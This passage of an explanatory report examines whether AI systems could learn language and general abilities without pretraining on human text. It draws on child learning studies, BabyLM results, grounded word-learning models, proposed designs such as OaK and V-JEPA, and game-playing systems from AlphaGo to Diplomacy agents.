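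The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose seal-hunting example Patel put to Sutton, gives a deeper reason for copying in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains compounds that release cyanide. Traditional cooks spend days scraping, grating, washing and waiting before they eat it. A cook who skipped some steps could still remove the bitter taste and would feel fine, because the remaining poison does its damage over years. She would learn by trial and error to skip them. She is better off copying her elders exactly, even if none of them can explain why.

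Children seem especially inclined to learn this way. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, including some steps that plainly did nothing. The chimpanzees tended to skip the useless steps, while three- and four-year-olds copied them. Copying steps that seem useless didn't help with the box, but it would save lives when preparing manioc.

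So copying is probably a large part of what a squirrel lacks, which counts against Sutton's view that copying is a small addition. But this doesn't show that an AGI needs pretraining. The manioc cook copies people she can see, in a situation she shares with them, and she already has her own reasons to want the food, while a base model gets only the words. An agent that learns from experience could copy people the way the cook does, as long as its design gave it some reason to.

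### Language models on a child's ration of words

BabyLM tests whether neural networks can learn language from as few words as children do. Entrants train their models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2025 they may go through the data no more than ten times. The organisers' collection of 100 million words includes 29 million from conversations with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from adult conversation and a simplified version of Wikipedia (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

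The models still imitate a corpus of human language, so they don't learn from scratch in the sense that matters to the AGI debate. The competition shows how little text a learner needs to learn language, but not whether it could do so without any.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, much like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The sentences have to be almost the same because probability depends on much more than grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give an example from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. It assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability 64 times as high as "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the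 second sentence uses rarer words.

Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, and individual people score about 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best BabyLM model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. However, GPT-BERT had some help from a larger model, because a third of the training text its developers put together came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by an LLM. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% in early May.

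The models do worse on the rare constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on between 10 and 100 million words, including a lot of transcribed speech. On questions like the one about the tall man, the models scored 55% with 10 million words and 52% with 100 million, barely better than guessing. They did improve, from 53% to 73%, at identifying who "herself" can refer to in sentences such as "The boy said the girl likes herself". Children's scores on this rise from 57.5% at about age four to 89% at six, although the tests for children work differently.

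Yang and colleagues also removed every sentence that directly illustrated the rules and trained new models on the rest. With 10 million words, these models still scored above chance on all four types of construction, though only slightly on some. So ordinary sentences contain some indirect evidence about rare constructions, and a network with no built-in grammar can use it, but less efficiently than a child does. GPT-5.4, which learned from vastly more text, scored above 90% on every part of the test.

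Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results neither refute Chomsky nor show that an inborn grammar is necessary. They also doubt that the models learn the way children do. A child hears each sentence once, while most of these models go through the same text between three and ten times. Training the models on Wikipedia instead of speech to children has no consistent effect on their grammar scores. Models also learn words in a different order. In *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (2025), Fyshe notes that babies' first words include "mommy" and "hi", whereas language models begin with very frequent words such as "on" and "his".

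Language models trained on about as many words as a child encounters learn much less about the world than about grammar. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing scores 50%, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a top score of 59.5% on the 2026 leaderboard for models trained on 100 million words. Another test describes people moving objects between boxes and asks what is in each box. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the standard GPT-2 design scored 17% on this test and the best new model scored 22%, while guessing would score 20%. More text doesn't quickly solve the problem. When *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared training on 10 million and 37 million words, one model's grammar score rose from 70% to 74%, but its world knowledge score stayed between 50% and 51%.

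Small models also lack reliable in-context learning, one of the most useful abilities of LLMs. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few to produce it, and they cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A ten-year-old, who has heard the equivalent of about 80 million tokens, can pick up the rules of a new card game.

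Children also have teachers and can see what people are talking about, but adding teachers and pictures hasn't helped the models much so far. In the winning entry for teacher feedback in 2025, a small model continued stories and learned by RL from a larger model's grades for coherence, readability and creativity. It scored 54.4 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for the best model that only read text. The only entry that used pictures scored below the organisers' own picture models. Either these models make poor use of teachers and pictures, or grades and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a parent and real surroundings.

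### Learning words from a baby's camera

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one baby wore on his head. In the recordings, the adults around him talked about whatever was going on. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) explains how the model works. One network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the words that someone said. Training makes the two lists more similar if the frame and the words come from the same moment, and less similar if they don't. After "ball" has come up in many different scenes, its numbers resemble those for frames with a ball in them, because the ball is what those scenes have in common.

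To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and asked it to pick the matching frame from four. It chose correctly about 62% of the time for 22 kinds of things from the baby's life, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of 64 kinds of objects from outside the recordings, it scored about 35%. Vong and Lake later repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children. They trained separate models on each child's recordings, and all the models learned to match words with objects.

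The model learned what some common words refer to, but it didn't learn to talk. The 2024 version averaged the words in each sentence, so it couldn't distinguish "dog chases cat" from "cat chases dog". It also had an advantage over a baby, because people had already transcribed the speech. For the larger experiment, this was done by speech-recognition software trained on a huge amount of other people's speech. But the 61 hours were only about 1% of the baby's waking life during that period, and he could also point at things, pick them up and drop them to see what his parents would say.

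Later work has made the training more realistic. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) presents a model that receives a child's recordings as one stream in chronological order, instead of going over shuffled clips many times, and still learns to match words with objects. Another difficulty is that parents often mention things that are out of view or hard to spot in a cluttered scene. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) address this with a system that first picks out possible objects and follows them for a few seconds, and only then looks for the ones that match the words. This gives the learner a prior about objects, which babies probably have too.

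### Agents that act and agents that invent codes

None of the camera models can act, so they can't learn from the results of their own actions. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent that could act. The agent started with random weights. It saw a simulated room as raw pixels and received a written instruction to pick up a particular object, such as a red one. It got a reward for picking up the right object and a penalty for the wrong one.

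The agent learned words for shapes, colours and positions, and could follow some instructions that combined them in new ways. It also learned new words faster once it knew some. But in practice, it didn't make good progress from reward alone. It also had to be trained to predict things, such as what it would see next.

A later DeepMind agent learned some words very quickly. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020), Hill and colleagues showed it an unfamiliar object along with the sentence "This is a dax", and it could then obey "Put the dax on the bed". It had practised with a great many other made-up names beforehand. The main limitation of this research is that a program produced all the sentences from templates. A child hears sentences that nobody designed for a lesson, including some about things the child can't see, such as taxes and dead grandparents.

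In other experiments, the agents get no human language and have to invent their own, as the Nicaraguan children did. Kottur and colleagues (2017) had two programs play a cooperative guessing game with 64 objects that differed in shape, colour and style. The first program saw the object, and the second had to find out two of its properties by exchanging symbols with the first. When they had plenty of symbols, the first program gave each object its own symbol. This worked for familiar objects, but the pair got only about a quarter of new ones right. The researchers then cut the vocabulary to a few symbols and wiped the first program's memory between turns. With these limits, it developed something like words for separate properties, and the pair got about three-quarters of new objects right.

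Invented codes can also be unlike human languages. People tend to use short words for common things, but Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) found that their agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs. Long messages took the agents no effort, whereas people get tired of talking. Experiments like these show that cooperation for reward can produce communication from nothing. However, the codes can express far less than Nicaraguan Sign Language, and an agent that had a language with that range would still have to learn English from people who speak it.

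By December 2026, no published system that started from random weights and had no corpus of human language could hold even a toddler's conversation. The most capable could follow short instructions in small simulated worlds. Models trained on a child-sized corpus learned a good deal of grammar but little about the world. Some of the gap may reflect a lack of effort, since nobody has given a machine a body, years of conversation and a reward for being understood. DeepMind instead built SIMA 2, a 2025 agent for simulated 3D worlds, around its pretrained Gemini model. Research on child-like learning from sight and speech together is still new, and its first dedicated competition, the BabyVLM Challenge, officially starts at *The BabyVLM Workshop* at NeurIPS 2026.

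## What would be built instead of a language model?

Researchers have proposed several designs for an AGI that doesn't start from a language model. Richard Sutton wants an agent that learns from its own stream of experience, David Silver wants to train one in simulated worlds, and Yann LeCun wants a system that learns how the world works mostly by watching it. Steven Byrnes expects researchers to discover the brain's learning algorithm, and a group at MIT and Harvard has proposed teaching a network to reason before training it on text.

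Investors have backed three of these designs. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*), and LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion (Transformer). Sutton's Oak Lab has raised an undisclosed sum (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify*).

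### OaK, an agent that sets its own problems

Sutton's design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". It is the eleventh of twelve steps in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), a research programme for the following five to ten years. The agent learns only from experience, and its designers build in as little knowledge of the world as possible. It has no separate training phase, so it learns and plans all the time.

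An option is a way of behaving combined with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". According to the blogger galtay's summary of Sutton's 2025 talk on the design, knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options. An abstract for another of Sutton's talks, from the computer science laboratory MIT CSAIL, lists five steps by which the agent builds its abilities.

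One alternative could be a robot in a flat. It gets a reward when its battery charges and a small penalty when it bumps into something. At first it has only camera pixels, a bump sensor and wheels that take ten commands a second.

1. **It creates a feature.** A feature is a number that the robot calculates from its sensations or from other features. The robot tries many combinations of pixels and keeps the useful ones. One of them happens to be high whenever an open doorway fills the view, though the robot has no word for doorways.
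2. **It sets itself a subproblem.** A high doorway feature sometimes leads to reward, so the robot sets itself the problem of making the feature high without too many bumps on the way.
3. **It learns an option.** By trial and error, it finds wheel commands that take it to the doorway from almost anywhere in the kitchen.
4. **It learns a model of the option.** After many trips, it can predict that the option takes about 8 seconds, rarely causes a bump, and ends with a view of the hall.
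5. **It plans.** The robot has learned another option in the same way, which takes it from the hall to the charger in 7 seconds. When its battery runs low in the kitchen, it imagines "doorway, then charger" and predicts a reward. This takes two predictions. Imagining the same trip one wheel command at a time would take 150.

The robot can then build new features out of old ones, such as one that is high when the charger is both visible and free. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he wants the same kind of knowledge to cover everything from tiny movements to flying between cities. He likes to use babies to show where the subproblems come from. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a lecture in which he played a video of a baby going from toy to toy and narrated its thoughts, such as whether it could get a toy to make a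 sound again.

### How much of OaK works?

Steps 2 to 5 work in very small worlds. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) tested them on a grid of two rooms connected by a gap. The agent started in one room and earned 1 point for reaching a goal in the other. A field of squares between the start and the gap took away 1 point per step. Each step of delay reduced the value of the reward by 1%, so the best route, which went around the field, was worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84 points.

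Reaching the gap is an obvious subproblem, but the agent can pose it in two ways. If it looks for the shortest path, it learns an option that goes straight through the costly field. The researchers instead kept the original rewards and added a bonus for stopping in the right place. The agent estimates the value of a state *s* by multiplying each feature *x* by a weight *w* and adding up the results. For the subproblem of reaching feature *i*, the bonus is

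(*w̄ᵢ* − *wᵢ*) × *xᵢ*(*s*),

where *wᵢ* is the feature's current weight and *w̄ᵢ* is one of the highest values that weight takes. Suppose the gap's weight is now 0.2 and its high value is 1. Stopping in the gap, where the feature equals 1, earns a bonus of 0.8. Stopping anywhere else earns no bonus, because the feature is 0 there. An agent that wants this bonus and still dislikes penalties learns to go around the field.

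Planning with a model of this option found the best route much faster than planning with single steps alone, while planning with the shortest-path option was slower. So an agent that invents its own skills can end up worse off if it sets itself the wrong problems. The bonus method also did best in a larger grid with four rooms, where a third of the agent's moves went in a random wrong direction.

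But the researchers supplied the features, chose the gaps as targets and ran the steps one after another. The robot in the flat would have to find the doorway in its pixels and run all the steps at once. According to The Tech, Sutton named two unsolved problems, creating new features and continual learning. A standard neural network that keeps training on new experience may forget what it knew or gradually lose its ability to learn. Sutton said this was the main reason he had no large-scale examples of OaK to show.

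His proposed remedy includes giving each weight its own learning speed, as Oak Lab plans to do. In the simplest case that Sutton and colleagues consider, each weight changes by *α* × error × input, where *α* is the step size. If the error is 2 and the input is 1, a weight with a step size of 0.5 changes by 1, and a weight with a step size of 0.001 changes by 0.002. With well-chosen step sizes, a new experience could change a few weights a lot and leave the others almost unchanged.

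OaK does not treat language specially. A spoken word is a sound, so the agent could learn a feature for it, and saying a word could be an option. If the robot learns that people often open the door after it says "door", it can plan to say "door", go through and charge. This is a plausible account of requests, but it is less clear how the robot would come to understand a history book, since nothing it does will change what happened in 1066. Sutton does want the agent's model to cover more than physics. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July 2026 that a model should answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?", which is far beyond any of the grid experiments.

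OaK's supporters can at least reply to Rothschild that useful abstractions don't have to come from language. Javed told Sequoia Capital that elite athletes have their own concepts for very specific movements, and that those who train alone sometimes have no names for them.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sutton's move. Sutton and Javed want to build a network with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, since storing the weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would make it about 100 times better in ten years. To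 reach 20 watts by then, they would need a version that runs on 2,000 watts today.

### Silver's superlearner

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that AI was running out of useful human data and would have to generate its own by acting. One of their examples is a health assistant that monitors a person's heart rate and sleep for months through a wearable device. Today, a developer might train such an assistant by asking people which of two pieces of advice sounds better. Silver and Sutton would reward it when the person slept better. An assistant trained on opinions can't learn that a strange-sounding tip works if all the raters mark it down.

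They also objected to imitating human reasoning. An AI trained to think like people 5,000 years ago might have explained the world through spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond those ideas, either AI would have needed to make predictions, test them and revise its ideas. This is a good argument for letting an AI run experiments, but not for starting it without human ideas, since the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had studied it first.

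The paper did not reject human data either. Its main example of learning from experience was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. It also used a pretrained language model.

Silver's company has dropped this human head start. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the investment in the company, describe a "superlearner" that has no pretraining or human data and learns from the results of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They say it could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. The agents would therefore invent their own language, presumably because it helps them work together. The experiments with invented codes suggest that this language might be quite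 unlike a human one, and the agents would still have to learn English.

The simulated world is the hardest part of this plan to get right. A chess simulator can be perfect because the rules fully define the game, which let AlphaZero practise without human games. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a kitchen or a conversation. In a simulator, an agent can discover only the laws of physics that the programmers put there, unless someone also connects it to real experiments.

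Sutton and Javed are critical of simulators that people build. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any such program will be a "small world". As an example of what it would leave out, he gave his interviewers' thoughts, which mattered to him because he had been talking to them about investment. The interviewers pointed out that some self-driving car companies do most of their training in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to notice where the simulation differs from the road and fix it. He would have the agent learn its own simulator from experience, so that it could correct the simulator's mistakes itself.

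If Javed is right, removing human text from the training data may just move the human knowledge into the simulator. That would still be an improvement if a system could learn thousands of skills from one simulator, as it can learn every chess opening from the rules alone, but not if engineers had to add more detail to the simulator for each new skill.

Ineffable has not had long to show which is the case. It had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), and Transformer didn't expect one for quite some time. The public evidence for its approach comes mainly from the programs Silver worked on at DeepMind.

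### LeCun's predictions without pixels

LeCun's design addresses the problem that Rothschild illustrated with the stolen bicycle. A system that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict even how each leaf in the background will move. The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a summary of the scene, and has to learn by itself what to include.

During training, developers hide part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into lists of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the second set of numbers from the first:

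loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder₂(hidden part) |

The visible part doesn't show exactly where each leaf will be, so including the leaves in the summary would only increase the loss. The position of a rolling ball is easier to predict, so the summary can include it. The encoders could make prediction perfect but useless by producing zeros for every video. To prevent this, the developers make the second encoder's weights slowly follow an average of the first encoder's weights instead of training the second encoder directly.

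In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings that included data on the arms' movements. This predictor learned how the summary of a scene changes when an arm moves.

To give the robot a task, a person shows it a photograph of the desired result. The system generates hundreds of possible movements and predicts the summary that each would lead to. It picks the movement whose predicted summary is closest to that of the photograph, carries it out, looks again and repeats the process. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training recordings, robot arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box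 in 65%. The system had received no reward and no training on that particular task.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample, and V-JEPA 2 is one. Javed said, more carefully, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself. V-JEPA 2 discovers its own way of describing a scene, but it plans one small movement at a time. For the cup and the box, the researchers also had to give it photographs of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the object. OaK is supposed to find such stages itself.

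The V-JEPA 2 team listed other problems. The robot was sensitive to the camera's position, so the researchers tried several positions by hand until one worked. Errors built up over longer plans. The robot also couldn't take instructions in words, which the team left for future work.

V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about videos, but only when connected to a language model. The researchers added a small network that translates the encoder's video summaries into the kind of input a pretrained language model receives for words, then trained the combination on images and videos paired with text. With a language model of about 8 billion weights, it scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a multiple-choice test about short videos where guessing would score about 33%. This was the best result at the time for a system of its size. The encoder had been trained without text before it was connected to the language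 model, so the result is good evidence that a system can learn to see without text, but it is no evidence that such a system can learn to talk, since the language model already could.

*VL-JEPA* (2025), a later model from Meta, fits language into the design more closely. It predicts a summary of the answer's meaning instead of producing the answer word by word. Even so, some of its starting weights came from pretrained language models.

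LeCun left Meta to pursue the larger plan at AMI Labs. According to Transformer, the company wants world models that can predict the effects of actions beyond the physical world, so that the models could break a goal like launching a product in a new market into smaller and smaller steps. Planning a product launch is much harder than moving a cup. The plan also relies less on reward than Sutton's or Silver's, because the system can learn most of what it knows by watching.

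### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes's design would build a world model, like LeCun's, and learn from reward, like Sutton's. It would combine a learner like the cortex with a separate source of inborn drives, and would pick up language as people do, by hearing it and later by reading. Byrnes thinks nobody has yet discovered the learning algorithm this would need. He isn't trying to build such a system, so there is no prototype.

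### Learning to reason before learning to read

*Position*, the 2025 paper by Han and colleagues, criticizes LLMs for tying reasoning to knowledge. Its evidence includes tests in esoteric programming languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and hardly anyone uses. In a typical one, the only way to add 3 and 4 may be to take 1 from the first number, add 1 to the second, and repeat until the first is zero. A good programmer who can sort a list in Python only has to express the same idea in the new symbols. The LLMs had trouble applying what they knew to the new languages, and the paper concludes that their reasoning fits their training data too closely.

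In the tests, the models' skill depended on familiar material, but the same is true of people to some extent. Someone who is quick at ordinary arithmetic will be much slower in base 7, but that doesn't mean they can't reason. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

Han and colleagues would replace next-token pretraining with RL from random weights. The network would practise on synthetic tasks, such as sorting symbols, progressing from easy to hard. Starting with small tasks matters because an untrained network can only succeed by luck. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens, its chance of guessing a particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. With ten symbols and a three-symbol answer, the chance is 1 in 1,000, so the network will earn some rewards to learn from.

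The network would also process only a little text at a time, so it would have fewer accidental patterns to exploit. It would look up facts in a large external memory instead of storing them in its weights. Developers would apply the network to tasks in ordinary language only after training it.

This last step is the weak point, because the proposal assumes that a network can learn general reasoning from meaningless symbols and then apply it to a legal contract or a family quarrel. Game-playing systems are a discouraging precedent, since years of RL made them superhuman at Go without making them any good at other subjects. Han and colleagues could answer that Go is a single task and that a wide enough range of tasks would force the network to learn something general. This is still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge.

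### Which designs would do without human text?

Of these designs, only Ineffable's uses no human text. The others postpone it or give it a smaller role. Javed wants Oak Lab's agents to encounter human culture as part of their experience, and the Alberta Plan gives human input a low priority because methods that rely on it usually don't scale well with computing power. A brain-like AGI could use text after learning to read. Han and colleagues' network would need a memory full of facts, most of which people have already written down. LeCun objects to text as the main source of knowledge, but not to including a language model in the system.

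A model trained without text can still learn from human data. V-JEPA 2's training videos include many of people cooking, repairing things and playing sports, and its robot recordings came from arms that people steered by remote control. By the usual standard of the AGI debate, then, V-JEPA 2 did not learn from scratch. Its success supports LeCun's view that video is a good way to learn how objects move, but not Silver's view that a learner should have no human behaviour to copy.

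The designs that use the least human data have achieved the least so far, perhaps because they are harder to build or because few people have worked on them. Javed told Sequoia Capital that results will almost certainly get worse before they get better, and that the big AI companies can't accept this because they have products to sell. He may be right, but this makes his approach hard for outsiders to judge, because an approach that would never work would also produce poor early results.

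## What happened when human data was removed from game-playing systems?

Games are good for comparing learning with and without human data, mostly recordings of people playing, because researchers have often tried both on the same game. In Go and chess, programs that never saw such recordings became the strongest in the world. In StarCraft and the seven-player board game Diplomacy, programs trained without them did much worse than ones that started by copying people.

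### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have eventually far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. On a computer of fixed speed, a chess programmer can improve a program only by adding knowledge, such as a rule that doubled pawns are weak. A few years later, on a faster computer, a program without the rule can look so many moves ahead that it wins anyway. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

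Most computer-chess researchers of the 1990s tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

Sutton has no objection in principle to starting with human knowledge and adding a scalable method later. In the essay, he argues that this goes wrong in practice because researchers become attached to human knowledge, have less time to work on scalable methods, and complicate their programs in ways that make them harder to scale. When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience, Sutton replied that this had always turned out badly because people "get locked into the human knowledge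 approach". He admitted that his explanation was speculative.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is mainly about knowledge that researchers write into a program by hand. He praises later speech recognition systems for learning from "huge training sets", which were recordings of people, so his history doesn't clearly count against programs that learn from human data. But he also wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and an LLM contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

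### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by imitating people. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers gave an early version 100,000 games played by top amateurs before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, appeared 19 months after the match and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists what the researchers did give the program: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

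AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random weights. For any position, it gives each move *a* a probability *pₐ* and estimates the result as a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search program uses these guesses to explore 1,600 continuations, spending more of them on moves that turn out well. This gives a better set of probabilities, *πₐ*. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the result *z* is 1 or −1. Training then reduces

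loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *πₐ* log *pₐ*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 60% of its continuations on it. Training moves the 10% towards 60%. If the network rated the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, training also moves the 0.2 towards 1. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

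After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. These results don't isolate the effect of removing human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on identical data, the new one was about 1,200 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

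"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" also reports a fairer comparison, in which the same kind of network was trained to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted 60.4% of the moves correctly and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Self-play alone therefore beat imitation alone, but this doesn't show that imitation is a bad way to begin, which is the question for anyone who wants to build an AGI on a language model.

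The closest test of the effect of human data is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. Master also had hand-designed features and search aids that Zero lacked, so we can't tell from the match whether the human games held it back. But the human games clearly didn't help much, since Silver and colleagues report that learning without them took only a few more hours.

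AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), training a new network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports how it performed against a leading program for each game.

| Game | Time to overtake an earlier champion program | Self-play games in full training | Result of 100-game match |
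|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The times are short because 5,000 specialised chips were producing games at once. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need 12,000 years to play 44 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing program can be both general and strong. But only the method was general, since the network that learned chess couldn't play Go.

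AlphaZero's search still needed a program containing the game's rules to work out the position after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learned its own model of the game instead. The model predicts only what matters for planning rather than the whole board: the reward, the good moves and the likely result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, and after 200 million frames of each, or about 39 days of play, its median score was 731% of a human tester's.

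MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it still practised in games where a computer enforced them perfectly. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he felt vindicated by the AlphaGo and AlphaZero results, although he thought they "could have gone either way" because prior knowledge can help.

### StarCraft: a game that was too hard to learn from nothing

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and command them in real time while seeing only part of the map. At each step, a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which began by imitating 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, it was better than 99.8%.

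The researchers then tested how much the human data mattered, by training versions that used less of it.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, only RL from random weights | 149 |
| Imitation, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitating network | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

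On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. Starting from human play raised the RL agent's score by 871 points, and continuing to use human data during RL raised it by another 520.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the difference using the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops. If it builds aircraft, it will do worse until it can use them well, which takes a long series of correct actions. Trial and error therefore pushes it back to ground troops, but it can learn from human recordings that aircraft can work. *SCC* (2020), a paper on another StarCraft program, likewise says that imitation taught AlphaStar strategies that would have been extremely hard to discover from scratch with RL.

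The tests used one map, one match-up and limited RL, so more training or a better method might have closed the gap. Sutton's explanation, that researchers get locked in, doesn't fit this case well, because Silver and several other creators of AlphaGo Zero also worked on AlphaStar, and they had already stopped using human games for Go when they found they could.

OpenAI took a different approach with Dota 2, a team game of similar complexity. Its program OpenAI Five learned by self-play without human recordings and beat a professional team. But OpenAI's engineers still put in a good deal of human knowledge. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the engineers designed the rewards by hand, simplified some rules and hard-coded parts of the play.

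### Diplomacy: learning the wrong conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They all write orders for their units at the same time, and one player's unit can support another player's attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, and in one position, random guessing had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either of the two that mattered. DORA instead takes a set of orders that already looks good and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. If the new set does better, DORA adds it to the options it considers. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game.

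The seven-player results depended on who else was playing. An agent trained on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly among six agents trained on human data. DORA had learned conventions that worked with its own copies but not with the other agents.

In a balanced two-player game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play can approach a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone. Self-play offers no such guarantee in cooperative games, because many conventions can work and people use only a few. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even infinite computing power wouldn't solve this problem. Their clearest example is that agents that learned to talk through self-play would almost certainly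 not end up speaking English.

Their own agent, Diplodocus, starts with a network that imitates human players and then learns to maximise

expected reward − *λ* × (distance from human play),

where *λ* sets how closely it sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With *λ* = 0.1, the formula recommends B 23% of the time. With *λ* = 0.01, it recommends B almost always. Diplodocus expects the other players to have a high *λ* but uses a low one itself, so it looks for the best response to people who play like people.

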